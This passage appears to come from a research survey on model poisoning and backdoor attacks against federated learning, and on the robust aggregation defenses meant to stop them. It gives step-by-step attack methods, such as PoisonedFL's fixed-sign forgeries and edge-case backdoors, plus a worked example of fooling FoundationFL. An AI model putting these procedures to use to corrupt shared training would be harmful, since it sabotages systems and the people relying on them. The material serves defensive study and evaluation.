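Earlier attackers started from the mean of the current honest updates and added a harmful shift. Measured from the server's center, such a forgery has two parts, the honest change since the last round and the shift. When the server shortens the whole difference, it shortens the harmful part too, and the honest part that remains still helps training. The new attack starts from the server's center, so the whole difference is harmful:

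1. The attacker mixes the previous result and the current honest mean, with 90 percent of the weight on the previous result.
2. It takes a fixed vector of ones and removes the part that points along this mix. What remains is at right angles to the direction of training.
3. It scales this vector to length 1, adds it to the previous result and sends the sum from every malicious worker.

With τ = 1, the server does not clip this forgery. Its result becomes the center for the next round, so the attack also moves the center. Momentum reduces the honest noise that could hide an attack, but it also makes the center easier for the attacker to follow. When momentum is high, the center changes slowly, which keeps the harmful direction nearly constant and lets the errors add up. Özfatura and colleagues found that the forged updates were on average closer in angle to the server's center than the honest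 mean was, so a filter based on angles might have removed honest workers first.

They tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 5 malicious workers out of 25, data from a single source and β = 0.99. The table shows the final accuracy in percent.

| Attack | Centered clipping, τ = 0.1 | Centered clipping, τ = 1 | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabeled data | 79.5 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| Reversed mean | 74.6 | 85.8 | 83.9 |
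| Small shift | 80.1 | 84.6 | 82.9 |
| Attack from the clipping point | 64.8 | 48.9 | 65.9 |

Centered clipping with τ = 1 is the best defense in the table's first three rows but the worst under the attack designed for it. Trimmed mean with momentum also scored 17 points lower under that attack than under the small-shift attack, although the convergence theorem for momentum covers trimmed mean at this share of malicious participants.

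The attack did less damage when the share of malicious workers was within the range that the proof for centered clipping covers. With 2 malicious workers (8 percent), accuracy at τ = 1 was 79.6 percent, compared with 86.8 percent under the small-shift attack. With 3 malicious workers (12 percent), it fell to 65.9 percent.

Özfatura and colleagues give their attacker full knowledge of the honest workers' data, but a version of the attack that uses only the previous result was also quite effective. Their repair makes the center unpredictable, a kind of secret that Kerckhoffs's principle permits. The server sorts the workers by how similar their momentum is to the reference and forms small random groups that mix similar and dissimilar workers. It then clips each group's average in turn, moving the center after every step. The repair restored most of the lost accuracy, but the tests used the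 attacks already described, none of which was designed for a moving center.

### One direction for the whole run

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, showed how much an attacker can gain just by keeping its forged updates consistent from round to round. They first examined why the 2019 attack by Fang, Cao and colleagues loses its effect over time against trimmed mean on MNIST. For roughly the first 1,000 rounds, only about 10 percent of the forged update's signs changed from one round to the next, and the model's error rate was high. Later, more than 40 percent changed each round, so successive forged updates largely canceled out and the model recovered.

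Their own attack, PoisonedFL, picks a random sign, +1 or −1, for every parameter before training starts and never changes it. Pushing a model far enough in almost any random direction ruins it, so the attacker does not need to know which direction is harmful. Each round works as follows:

1. The attacker subtracts the previous global model from the current one to get the server's last aggregated update.
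2. It removes its own estimated contribution, and uses what is left to judge how large honest changes are on each parameter.
3. It sends a vector with the chosen signs and these relative sizes. The vector's total length is a multiple, c, of the length of the server's last update, and c starts at 8.
4. It checks whether the model has moved in the chosen direction over the last 50 rounds. If not, the server has probably been filtering the forgeries out, and the attacker multiplies c by 0.7.

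The check is a standard statistical test. In a model with 10,000 parameters, about 5,000 signs would match by chance, and the attacker counts roughly 5,117 or more matches as success. The attacker never sees an honest update and doesn't know the aggregation rule. It adapts to the defense using only the models the server sends to everyone.

Xie, Fang and Gong simulated 1,200 honest workers and 240 fake ones, with a tenth of them taking part in each round. The table gives error rates on MNIST in percent. The attackers in the three middle columns could see all the honest updates.

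| Defense | No attack | Small shift | Min-Max | Min-Sum | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 2.1 | 2.3 | 97.9 | 2.7 | 90.0 |
| Median | 4.7 | 4.3 | 8.5 | 6.3 | 86.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 3.9 | 88.7 |
| FLDetector | 4.7 | 6.7 | 95.2 | 99.7 | 90.0 |
| FLTrust | 3.4 | 3.4 | 12.6 | 8.9 | 88.7 |

Guessing would give an error rate of about 90 percent. Across five datasets and nine aggregation methods, PoisonedFL raised the model's error rate close to that of guessing, or above it, in 29 of 45 cases. On the shopping records, however, the 2019 attack was stronger against trimmed mean, raising its error to 70.0 percent, compared with 53.9 percent for PoisonedFL.

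An obvious countermeasure is to look for workers whose signs never change. Xie, Fang and Gong tried this, then had the attacker flip a small random portion of the signs in each round, which defeated the check and barely weakened the attack. They did not test worker momentum or centered clipping, both of which would be hard to use in their setting, where each worker appears in about one round in ten.

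### FLDetector

*FLDetector* (Zaixi Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses workers' past updates to decide which workers to remove. The idea is that an honest worker's updates all come from the same data, so the next one should be predictable. The server predicts it by taking the worker's last update and adding the change expected from how the global model has moved since. It estimates that change with L-BFGS, which infers the curvature of the loss from earlier models and updates. A worker whose updates differ greatly from the predictions over several rounds gets a high suspicion score. The server removes such workers and trains with the rest using an existing robust rule.

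Defenses that use past updates make a new assumption, that honest workers are consistent over time and malicious ones are not. PoisonedFL is designed to make malicious workers consistent too, and it raised FLDetector's error rate on MNIST from 4.7 to 90.0 percent.

Attacks that were not built around consistency can also defeat FLDetector. Min-Max and Min-Sum date from 2021, the year before the detector. On MNIST, the error rate under Min-Sum was 99.7 percent with FLDetector, compared with 6.3 percent with the median and 2.7 percent with plain averaging. The detector probably expelled honest workers and left the malicious ones in control. On CIFAR-10, the error rate under Min-Sum was 90.0 percent with FLDetector and 50.9 percent with plain averaging.

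FLDetector did better against other attacks. Under the 2019 attack by Fang, Cao and colleagues, its error rate on four of the five datasets was the same as with no attack. A test limited to that attack would have made FLDetector look better than the median.

Two papers that propose rival defenses report related problems. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) finds that FLDetector often fails to identify malicious workers during training, and attributes this to differences between honest workers' data. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) says that existing detectors often flag honest workers, especially when targeted and untargeted attacks occur together. Proposing a rival defense creates an incentive to make older detectors look worse, but the Min-Sum results are consistent with both papers' findings.

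### FLTrust

In the classification of defenses by Khan and colleagues, FLDetector needs no data on the server, while FLTrust needs a small dataset. Cao, Fang and colleagues introduced FLTrust in 2021 to give the server a reference that no worker can influence. In each round the server trains on its own clean examples and obtains an update g₀. It then does the following:

1. It computes the cosine similarity between g₀ and each worker's update. This is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.
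2. It uses the similarity as the worker's trust score and replaces negative scores with zero.
3. It rescales every update to the length of g₀ and averages them, weighted by trust score.

The malicious update (−9, −18) from the first example points directly away from (1, 2), so it would get no weight. The rescaling also means an attacker gains nothing by exaggerating an update. With a good reference, the server does not need an honest majority.

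FLTrust held up well against the older attacks in the MNIST table and against XFED, an uncoordinated attack. But PoisonedFL raised FLTrust's error rate to about 88 percent or more on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images. Two of FLTrust's designers, Fang and Gong, helped develop PoisonedFL.

PoisonedFL defeated FLTrust without corrupting the clean data. FLTrust scores each round separately, and a random direction is almost at right angles to any given update, so its similarity to g₀ is slightly positive about half the time. The forgeries then receive a little weight, which matters most when the honest scores are also low. This probably explains part of the failure. According to Xie, Fang and Gong, all the defenses they tested failed because filtering and clipping weaken the attack in each round, but whatever gets through always pushes the model in the same direction. At the end of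 training, more than 90 percent of the model's total changes had the signs the attacker chose.

Defenses that use clean data also assume that the server's examples resemble the workers' data. On the shopping records, FLTrust had an error rate of 21.5 percent without any attack, compared with 8.7 percent for plain averaging. Min-Max raised FLTrust's error to 65.2 percent, almost as high as the 67.3 percent under PoisonedFL. Özfatura and colleagues add that privacy may prevent the server from holding clean data.

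*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces trusted data with trusted workers. The server knows that at least two workers are honest and uses their updates to identify the honest cluster among the rest. The paper says that FLTrust and similar defenses degrade severely when malicious workers alternate between honest and harmful rounds to gain trust. That explanation fits defenses that keep a reputation for each worker better than it fits FLTrust, which recomputes its scores every round. EnCAgg also assumes that attackers do not know the aggregation rule, a weaker threat model than the one used for Krum in 2017. An attacker who took over one of the trusted workers would control some of the updates that the server uses as its reference.

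### Synthetic updates

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, object to both new rules and trusted data. New rules keep falling to new attacks, they argue, and a server can rarely know what its workers' data look like. Their method, FoundationFL, keeps trimmed mean or the median and changes the input:

1. For each parameter, the server records the largest and smallest values that any worker sent. This gives two extreme vectors.
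2. It measures each update's distance to both vectors and takes the smaller distance as the update's score.
3. It selects the update with the highest score, the one farthest from the extremes, and adds several copies of it to the list.
4. It applies trimmed mean or the median to the longer list.

The copies make the list more uniform, so outliers should have less influence. The designers prove convergence under their assumptions and report that their rule outperformed ten others in tests with 12 attacks and six datasets.

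The method uses no outside information, so its success depends on selecting an honest update to copy. The threat model assumes that the attacker knows the rule and all the workers' updates but cannot access the synthetic ones, because the server is secure. This protection is weak, because an attacker who knows the workers' updates and the published formula for computing the synthetic ones from them can work out which update the server will select.

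In a small example of how an attacker might use this, five honest workers send (0.6, −1.0), (0.8, −1.4), (1.0, −0.6), (1.2, −1.2) and (1.4, −0.8), with a mean of (1, −1). Following the 2019 attack on trimmed mean, two malicious workers send (0.5, −0.5), which is just below the honest values on the first parameter and just above them on the second. The extreme vectors are then (1.4, −0.5) and (0.5, −1.4). The forged update is 0.9 from both, while every honest update is within about 0.73 of at least one, so the server copies the forgery. If the server adds three copies, a trimmed mean that drops two values from each end returns (0.65, −0.65). Without them it would have returned (0.8, −0.8), which is closer to the honest mean.

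The problem can also arise in larger models, because a forgery that is at the top of the range on half the parameters and at the bottom on the rest is far from both extreme vectors. The example covers only one round and doesn't measure accuracy after a full training run. The designers' own results for full runs are favorable. A direct test would let the attacker choose its updates so that the server copies them.

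## Norm clipping and harmful behavior on rare inputs

Norm clipping needs neither a record of past updates nor trusted data. The server sets a length limit M and shrinks every longer update to that length, keeping its direction, before it averages:

Δᵢ → Δᵢ / max(1, ‖Δᵢ‖ / M).

In the first five-worker example, the malicious update (−9, −18) has a length of about 20. With M = 3, the server shrinks it to about (−1.3, −2.7) and leaves the four honest updates unchanged, since each is shorter than 2.4. The average is then about (0.53, 1.06), which is about half the honest step but in the right direction.

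*Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) describes clipping as widely adopted in industrial federated learning. One attraction is that clipping applies to each update separately, so it could in principle work with encryption that shows the server only the sum of the updates, whereas Krum and the median need to compare individual updates. In 2019 and 2020, researchers publicly disagreed about whether clipping also stops backdoors.

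### The case for clipping

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested clipping on EMNIST digits written by 3,383 people, with about 100 images each. Each person was one worker, and the server sampled 30 workers per round. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s as 1s only when they were written by 30 chosen people, which covered around 300 images. Honest workers could hold the same kinds of 7s with correct labels.

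The attacker tries to replace the global model with a backdoored model w*. It trains w*, subtracts the current model w and sends 30 · (w* − w). Late in training the honest updates are small, so averaging over 30 equally weighted workers brings the global model close to w*. Clipping would shrink any update whose norm exceeds the limit M, so Sun and colleagues assume the attacker knows M. The attacker then keeps w* within M/30 of w, which is 0.1 for M = 3, and the scaled update passes unclipped.

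The experiments made either 3.3 percent of workers malicious (about 112 workers, or one attacker in every round) or 0.33 percent (about 11 workers, or one attacker every tenth round). The backdoor weakened once the malicious share fell below 1 percent. With an attacker in every round, clipping updates to a norm of 5 did not stop the backdoor, but a limit of 3 did, with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. In most rounds, 90 percent of honest updates had norms below 2, so a limit of 3 rarely changed them. With a limit of 5, adding a little random noise to the parameters also suppressed the backdoor. The paper describes clipping as a possible defense against "current backdoor attacks" and lists better attacks as an open question.

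Other tests were less favorable. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) had already tried clipping with noise on word prediction, and found that settings strong enough to stop the backdoor also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reported one test in which clipping with noise reduced the backdoor's success to 16 percent with little loss of accuracy, but on Reddit comments, clipping alone left three backdoors working 60 to 70 percent of the time.

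### Backdoors that honest workers seldom correct

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) responded with backdoors on natural but rare inputs. They call a set of examples "edge-case" if each example has probability at most some small *p* under the training data distribution. The attacker chooses the labels.

The main example uses CIFAR-10, which has no pictures of Southwest Airlines planes. The attacker collected 245 photographs of these planes, used 196 for training, added rotated copies to make 784 images, and labeled them all "truck". The attacker mixed these with ordinary CIFAR-10 images so that the model would stay accurate on everything else. The simulation had 200 workers, 10 of whom took part in each round, with one attacker taking part every tenth round.

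Clipping limits how far the attacker can push the model in one round. Honest workers must undo the shift between attacks, and they do so only if their data include similar inputs. Suppose the attacker strikes every tenth round, each attack can raise the wrong answer's score by 0.1, and the model gives the wrong answer once the total passes 0.5. If honest training undoes 20 percent of the shift each round, the total never exceeds about 0.11. If it undoes only 0.5 percent because the input is rare, the total reaches about 1.9 after 50 attacks. Halving the clipping limit would halve both totals, but the second would still exceed 0.5, so the backdoor on the rare input would still work.

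Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by giving honest workers some of the rare images, correctly labeled. The backdoor grew weaker as honest workers held more of these images. It was still fairly strong when the attacker had half of them and about 2 percent of honest workers shared the rest.

### Which defenses failed

In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker poisons the training data and then trains normally. In the stronger version, the attacker also keeps its model within a chosen distance of the global model, pulling it back whenever training moves it too far. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10. RFA approximates the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

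| Defense | Poisoned data only | Poisoned data and a tuned distance |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | backdoor succeeds, but more slowly | backdoor succeeds |
| RFA | backdoor succeeds, but more slowly | backdoor succeeds |
| Krum | blocked | backdoor succeeds |
| MultiKrum | blocked | backdoor succeeds |

The paper plots backdoor accuracy for each round but doesn't tabulate final values, so its results are better for judging each defense than for ranking them. On a second task, where the attacker labeled positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative, MultiKrum failed even when the attacker only poisoned data. Krum could make the stronger attack more effective, because when it selects the poisoned update, no honest updates dilute it.

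On CIFAR-10, the attack failed against Krum, MultiKrum and RFA when its distance was set to 2. It succeeded after Wang and colleagues made the distance smaller and let it shrink further during training. Testers who had stopped at the first setting would have recorded three successful defenses. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) did not test trimmed mean or the median, an omission that one of its NeurIPS reviewers raised.

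### Why the verdict changed

Norm clipping failed mainly because the attacker's goal changed. Sun and colleagues adapted their attack to the clipping limit but kept a target that honest workers could correct. Wang and colleagues also ran an EMNIST experiment with 3,383 workers, 30 per round. Their attacker took 7s from old Swedish church records, whose handwriting differs from that of the EMNIST writers, and labeled them as 1s. The server's limit was 2, tighter than the 3 that had worked before, and the attacker appeared only every tenth round instead of every round. Wang and colleagues report that tuned attacks got past all the defenses they considered. The two teams used different networks, and neither tested common and rare targets against the same clipped system, so it is uncertain how much the rare target helped the attacker.

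The other cause is the measurements. Accuracy on a standard test set is an average, and the CIFAR-10 test set contains no Southwest planes, so a model that labels every such plane a truck can score as well as a clean model. Even if ten of the 10,000 test images showed Southwest planes, getting all ten wrong would lower accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Sun and colleagues did measure the backdoor separately, but only on the 7s they had chosen as targets. Their finding that clipping stopped the backdoor was sound for those inputs but did not show whether clipping would work on rarer ones.

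These causes call for different remedies. Better measurement would have revealed the planted behavior but would not have made clipping stronger. But to find the behavior, testers would have had to think of the rare input themselves, because an average over ordinary data doesn't show which inputs trigger it.

### From adversarial examples to backdoors

Wang and colleagues also argue that such backdoors are hard to avoid in principle. An adversarial example is an input with a small alteration that makes a model misclassify it. Their theorem starts from a model that has such an alteration, of size at most ε, for each of *m* rare inputs. It then shows that a change to the weights of a single layer can produce the same mistakes on the unaltered inputs, while the model's answers on a given set of ordinary examples stay the same. The size of that change is at most

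ε · √m / ρ.

The proof chooses new weights so that the layer responds to an unaltered plane as it used to respond to the altered one, and later layers then make the same mistake. Each example adds a linear equation that the new weights must satisfy, and ρ measures how distinct the layer's responses to the examples are. With 784 plane images, √m is 28. A companion lower bound shows that the change in weights must be large if an ordinary example produces nearly the same response as a target, which is another reason to choose unusual targets.

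The theorem covers fully connected networks with a standard activation function and weights of limited size. It also requires that no example's response be a combination of the others, so the layer must have at least as many inputs as there are examples. Covering all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would require a layer with more than 50,000 inputs. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that responses in real networks are highly correlated, which could make the bound useless. The theorem proves only that a backdoored model exists nearby, so experiments are needed to test whether an attacker can move training there past a particular defense.

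Detecting backdoors is also hard in the worst case. Deciding whether a network matches a given correct function on every possible input is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently for all networks unless P = NP. A defender may still find many actual backdoors. For example, a defender who suspects that a network mishandles pictures of Southwest planes can test it on some.

The other result constructs two functions that differ only in a tiny region of the input space. Both are flat elsewhere, so gradients there can't guide a search toward the difference. The printed proof mistakenly places the difference where the average of an input's *n* coordinates is at least 1/2, a region that contains half of all inputs under the proof's assumption of uniformly distributed data. Raising the threshold to 3/4 repairs the argument, because the region's probability is then at most e^(−n/8). Real images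 are far from uniformly distributed, and NeurIPS's reviewers questioned both the uniformity assumption and whether the rare images in the experiments were close to that improbable.

### Honest workers with unusual data

A server that tightens its defenses to stop these attacks can also exclude honest workers. Wang and colleagues gave ten honest workers correctly labeled images of Southwest planes and counted how often the server accepted each worker's update. Krum never selected an update from them. MultiKrum accepted some, mainly when several of these workers took part in the same round, because their updates then resembled one another.

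In a separate experiment, one of 91 honest workers had 588 extra images of planes from WOW, another airline, all correctly labeled. An attacker sent updates trained on mislabeled Southwest planes for 50 rounds. Krum rejected both of them. This kept the backdoor out, but the model did not learn to recognize the WOW planes. The researchers measured the disparity with the ratio

lowest accuracy on any worker's data / highest accuracy on any worker's data,

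which is 1 when the model serves everyone equally well. The ratio was lower with Krum than with no defense. Without a defense, the model learned from the unusual honest worker and from the attacker alike.

Noise had a similar drawback. The paper lists noise among the defenses its attacks withstand, but in its own experiment, enough noise stopped the backdoor. That much noise also lowered overall accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on correctly labeled Southwest planes even more. Average accuracy would again understate the damage, which in this case came from the defense.

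Clipping is gentler because it shortens updates without discarding them, but workers with more data tend to send longer updates, so a tight limit shortens theirs the most. A suitable limit also depends on the task. In *FTA* (2023), a typical honest update in the tenth round had a length of 0.3 on a set of clothing images and 1.2 on FEMNIST's handwriting. The server set its limit from the average length of the updates, which stopped earlier backdoors on the clothing images and two sets of photographs but was too loose to restrain them on FEMNIST. The paper's own attack needed only short updates and succeeded on all four datasets.

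Rare words are an especially easy target for an attacker on a text model. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) describes an attack that changes only the parameters representing a few rare words. With the tightest clipping limit that left ordinary performance intact, the backdoor ended up nearly as effective as without clipping. Tighter limits weakened the backdoor but also reduced the model's ordinary performance.

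### Clipping in later tests

Attackers can also get past clipping without relying on rare inputs. Wen and colleagues built an attack for clipped systems in which the attacker simulates several future rounds of honest training on its own data, then chooses the update whose backdoor best survives them. On CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous data, they tested a backdoor that used an added pixel pattern. The attacker contributed 100 of 20,000 updates, all in the first quarter of training. Average backdoor accuracy after the last attack was 74 percent, compared with 48 percent for the older method.

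The gain was much smaller for the Lanthimos tweets, from 27 to 30 percent. Those low figures suggest that a rare-input backdoor doesn't always last under clipping when the attacker appears only occasionally. Wen and colleagues found that Krum, MultiKrum and the median could all mitigate their attack, which they designed against clipping alone. They recommend keeping clipping, because it stops enormous updates, and adding other defenses.

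*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) supports that advice with a large benchmark. The table averages results over seven data-poisoning attacks, two training methods and two levels of heterogeneity. Most of the attacks are backdoors, and one is the rare-input attack. CRFL clips the model's parameters and adds noise. FLAME groups updates by direction to filter out suspicious ones, then clips the rest and adds noise.

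| Defense | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary accuracy, MNIST | Ordinary accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 76.7% | 57.9% | 89.6% | 64.2% |
| Norm clipping | 75.6% | 54.5% | 91.5% | 70.8% |
| CRFL | 76.0% | 63.4% | 88.3% | 53.9% |
| Krum | 29.1% | 9.0% | 88.4% | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 22.2% | 17.9% | 95.3% | 67.8% |

Clipping alone barely reduced the attacks' success on average. On CIFAR-10, its effect ranged from an 18-point reduction to a 12-point increase, depending on the setting. The paper specifies the clipping limits only in its accompanying code, and a looser or tighter limit could change these figures.

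Krum let far fewer attacks through, but in three of the four settings with heterogeneous data it was 10 to 19 points less accurate than plain averaging under the same attacks, a loss obscured by its average accuracy. Its low attack success rates may also understate its vulnerability, because Zhang and colleagues kept the attacks close to their original settings instead of tuning them to each defense. Wang's team and Baruch's had both gotten backdoors past Krum by limiting how far their updates strayed.

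## How the defenses and attacks had been tested

Most defense papers reported good results, and most attack papers reported that the same defenses failed. Much of the disagreement came from how the experiments were set up. Designers often tested defenses under conditions that made them look stronger than they were, while attack papers often gave the attacker far more workers than anyone could plausibly control.

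### Six pitfalls in 50 defense papers

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defenses for federated learning and identified six recurring weaknesses in the experiments, which they call pitfalls.

| Pitfall | How common | Effect on the defense's results |
|---|---|---|
| Data that is hard to poison | MNIST in 35 papers, and alone in 6 | looks stronger |
| Identically distributed data | about 50% | looks stronger |
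| Slow training algorithm | about 40% | looks weaker |
| No test with a large, changing population of workers | 76% | can go either way |
| Naive attacks | about 40% | looks stronger |
| No results for individual workers | 96% | hides uneven damage |

The MNIST counts come from the paper's list of the 50 works. The paper's abstract gives the share of works that used only MNIST as about 30 percent, but the list does not support that figure.

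To measure how much these choices matter, Khan and colleagues re-tested trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover. FedRecover is a 2023 method for repairing a model after an attack. Its server stores every update from the original training, then repeats the training without the workers flagged as malicious. To reduce the load on the remaining workers, it estimates most of their new updates from the stored ones and requests real updates only at the start, at the end and at regular intervals. In most of the re-tests, 20 percent of the workers were malicious and used the 2019 attack by Fang and colleagues.

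### Easy data and similar workers

With a fast training algorithm, trimmed mean under attack lost only a point or two of accuracy on MNIST, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by as much as 50 percent. Baruch and colleagues had found that easy tasks give an attacker little opportunity to do damage, so a tester who uses only MNIST cannot tell whether the defense stopped the attack or the attack would have failed anyway. Running the same attack against plain averaging would help distinguish these cases.

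FedRecover showed the same pattern. On MNIST, the attack reduced accuracy from 92 to 80 percent, and FedRecover brought it back to 91. On a set of clothing images, the attack reduced accuracy from 75.2 to 64 percent, and FedRecover raised it to 72.7. But on the harder FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets, the repaired models remained 11 and 19 points below the originals because the server's estimates of the missing updates were less accurate.

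Like an easy task, identically distributed data keeps honest updates close together, which makes a forged one easier to spot. A test on heterogeneous data can also be too mild, depending on how the tester divides the data. One common scheme, from Fang and colleagues, sorts workers into groups and gives each group mostly images of one class, so workers in the same group still have very similar data. Another scheme uses a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random proportions, to give each worker its own mix of classes and its own amount of data. Khan and colleagues found that the second scheme resembles real federated data more closely.

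They compared the two schemes on the clothing images, each at its most heterogeneous setting. Without an attack, trimmed mean reached 84 percent accuracy with the grouped data and 86 percent with the Dirichlet data. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 75 percent with the grouped data and 59 percent with the Dirichlet data. A tester who saw only the results without an attack would have judged the two schemes about equally hard.

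### Weak attacks and misleading averages

The naive attacks in the survey are static ones such as random noise, reversed signs and relabeled data. In the Dirichlet test above, replacing the 2019 attack with the stronger one by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr reduced trimmed mean's accuracy from 59 to 51 percent.

Khan and colleagues also built an adaptive attack on FLDetector. The attack forges updates that stay close to the detector's predictions, and in nearly every setting at least some malicious workers escaped detection. Missed detections also matter for FedRecover, which relies on a detector to identify the workers to exclude. When the detector missed 30 percent of the malicious workers and wrongly expelled 30 percent of the honest ones, FedRecover reached 67 percent accuracy on a task where training without an attack reached 82 percent. A test that gives FedRecover a perfect list of malicious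 workers leaves out the effect of these detection errors.

The choice of metric can hide damage from a strong attack. On FEMNIST, the attack on trimmed mean reduced overall accuracy from 82 to 66 percent, but accuracy for most individual workers ended up below 66 percent. Someone with unusual handwriting may lose much more accuracy than the average drop.

High accuracy on common classes can also hide damage to rare ones. Khan and colleagues removed 90 percent of the images from all but one CIFAR-10 class. Under attack, overall accuracy fell from 68 to 48 percent, while the average of the ten per-class accuracies fell from 52 to 27 percent. Accuracy on the large class was still 64.3 percent under attack. These figures imply that the other nine classes averaged about 48 percent before the attack and 23 percent under it.

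### A pitfall that makes defenses look weaker

Federated averaging needs far fewer rounds than training in which workers send single gradients, so the attacker has fewer opportunities. In the original FedRecover study, training on MNIST took 2,000 rounds, and the attack reduced accuracy from 96 to 81 percent. Khan and colleagues used federated averaging with well-chosen settings and reached 98 percent accuracy in 50 rounds. The same attack reduced it only to 96 percent.

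FedRecover then repaired the model completely, but so did restarting training with only the honest workers and the same number of real updates. On a harder task, with forty rounds of real updates, restarting gave about 80 percent accuracy, compared with about 76 percent for FedRecover. A repair method needs to outperform retraining without the malicious workers. FedRecover also has to store the old updates, which took about 200 gigabytes for 1,000 rounds on MNIST.

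### How many workers an attacker could control

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) examined how much of this research applies to federated learning in production. Attack papers had assumed that up to 25 percent of workers were malicious, and defense papers up to 50 percent. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25 percent would be about 250 million phones.

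Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker. One breaks into a device and can send any update. The other only supplies the device with bad data, and the device's unmodified software computes the update. The second attack is easier to carry out on many devices but does less damage per device, because some updates can't be produced by training on any data.

| | Earlier studies of untargeted attacks | What Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic |
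|---|---|---|
| Total workers | 50 to 100 | 1,000 to 10 billion devices, or 2 to 100 organizations |
| Workers in each round | all | a small fraction of devices, or all organizations |
| Malicious workers sending forged updates | 20 to 50% | at most 0.01% of devices |
| Malicious workers with poisoned data | 20 to 50% | at most 0.1% of devices |

Their case for the low shares is mainly economic. They estimate that an attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and modify them. At that price, a quarter of Gboard's installations would cost more than $6 billion, and 0.01 percent would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to evade malware scanners and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Someone with that much access to people's phones could make money more directly through bank fraud or stolen passwords. An insider at the app's developer might reach a much larger share,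 but could probably control the server as well, and no aggregation rule protects against that.

These limits come from earlier surveys and discussions among specialists, not from measured attacks. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which gave them unusual knowledge of production systems but means outsiders cannot easily check the figures. The attacker they assume knows the aggregation rule but, unlike the attacker in most earlier threat models, cannot see the honest workers' data or updates.

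### Rare attackers against plain averaging

Shejwalkar and colleagues then tested these shares on simulated populations of devices, using existing attacks and stronger ones of their own. They tested only untargeted attacks. The table gives the accuracy they report for plain averaging, in percent.

| Data | Workers | No attack | 0.1% with poisoned data | 0.01% sending forged updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
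| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives different figures for FEMNIST, a loss of about 5 points from poisoned data and about 2 from forged updates. It concludes that plain averaging is highly robust in practice, and that this contradicts the established view that one malicious worker can ruin it.

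The way Shejwalkar and colleagues measured accuracy largely explains the contradiction. They score each run by its best round, which can come before the attack, so accuracy stays high in their results. On FEMNIST, the server samples 50 workers per round. If 0.01 percent of workers are malicious, only about one round in 200 includes one of them, but the chance that at least one takes part during 500 rounds is about 92 percent. When the server averages the updates, that worker multiplies its own by an enormous number such as 10²⁰. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves write that selecting a single such worker prevents any further learning.

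Averaging therefore still fails, as Blanchard and colleagues proved it would, but later in the training run. An operator who notices the collapse and has saved earlier versions of the model can go back to a good one. This protection is useful, but it comes from the operator's backups and the low chance of selecting an attacker.

The evidence for simple defenses is stronger. With norm clipping, MultiKrum or trimmed mean, no attack at the realistic shares of malicious workers reduced accuracy by more than about one point on any of the three datasets. Even with 1 percent of workers malicious, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings. To see whether slow poisoning would eventually succeed, Shejwalkar and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds with 0.1 percent of workers sending forged updates. MultiKrum and trimmed mean were unaffected, and accuracy with norm clipping fell by less than 5 points.

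They recommend clipping because it takes little computation. MultiKrum compares every pair of updates, so its computation grows with the square of the number of workers in a round, which can be 5,000 in production, while clipping's grows only in proportion to that number. Clipping also kept ordinary accuracy on heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data at 86.6 percent, the same as averaging, whereas Krum reached only 46.9 percent with no attacker present. Limiting how much data each worker may contribute also takes little computation, and it weakens attackers who can only poison data.

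The conclusion does not cover backdoors, which persisted despite clipping in tests by Wen and colleagues. Fake participants are another gap because they may cost much less than hijacked phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite a news report that Facebook shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019. They argue that a provider that cannot keep out millions of fake accounts should fix that before deploying federated learning.

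For groups of hospitals or banks, they found that poisoned data from a small share of patients or customers had no effect even on plain averaging. They did not test forged updates in this setting. They argue that such attacks are unlikely because the members have signed contracts, maintain their systems professionally and would risk prosecution.

### A test with 342,477 workers

Khan and colleagues ran an even larger simulation on posts by 342,477 users of the programming forum Stack Overflow, treating each user as a worker. The server sampled 50 workers in each of 1,500 rounds to train a language model with plain averaging. The 2019 attack did serious damage when 20 percent of the workers were malicious. It had no effect below a threshold that they give as 5 percent in one passage and 2 percent in another.

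Two percent of this population is almost 7,000 devices, so the result supports the view that large systems are hard to attack. But it is weaker evidence for averaging than it seems, because the attack may have been too naive. At 2 percent, a round of 50 includes one malicious worker on average, which should be enough to do damage. The attack must have sent updates much smaller than averaging would have let through. Khan and colleagues suggest that the dataset explains why Shejwalkar and colleagues saw damage at 0.01 percent, but the strength of the forged updates is another likely reason.

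### Backdoors under practical constraints

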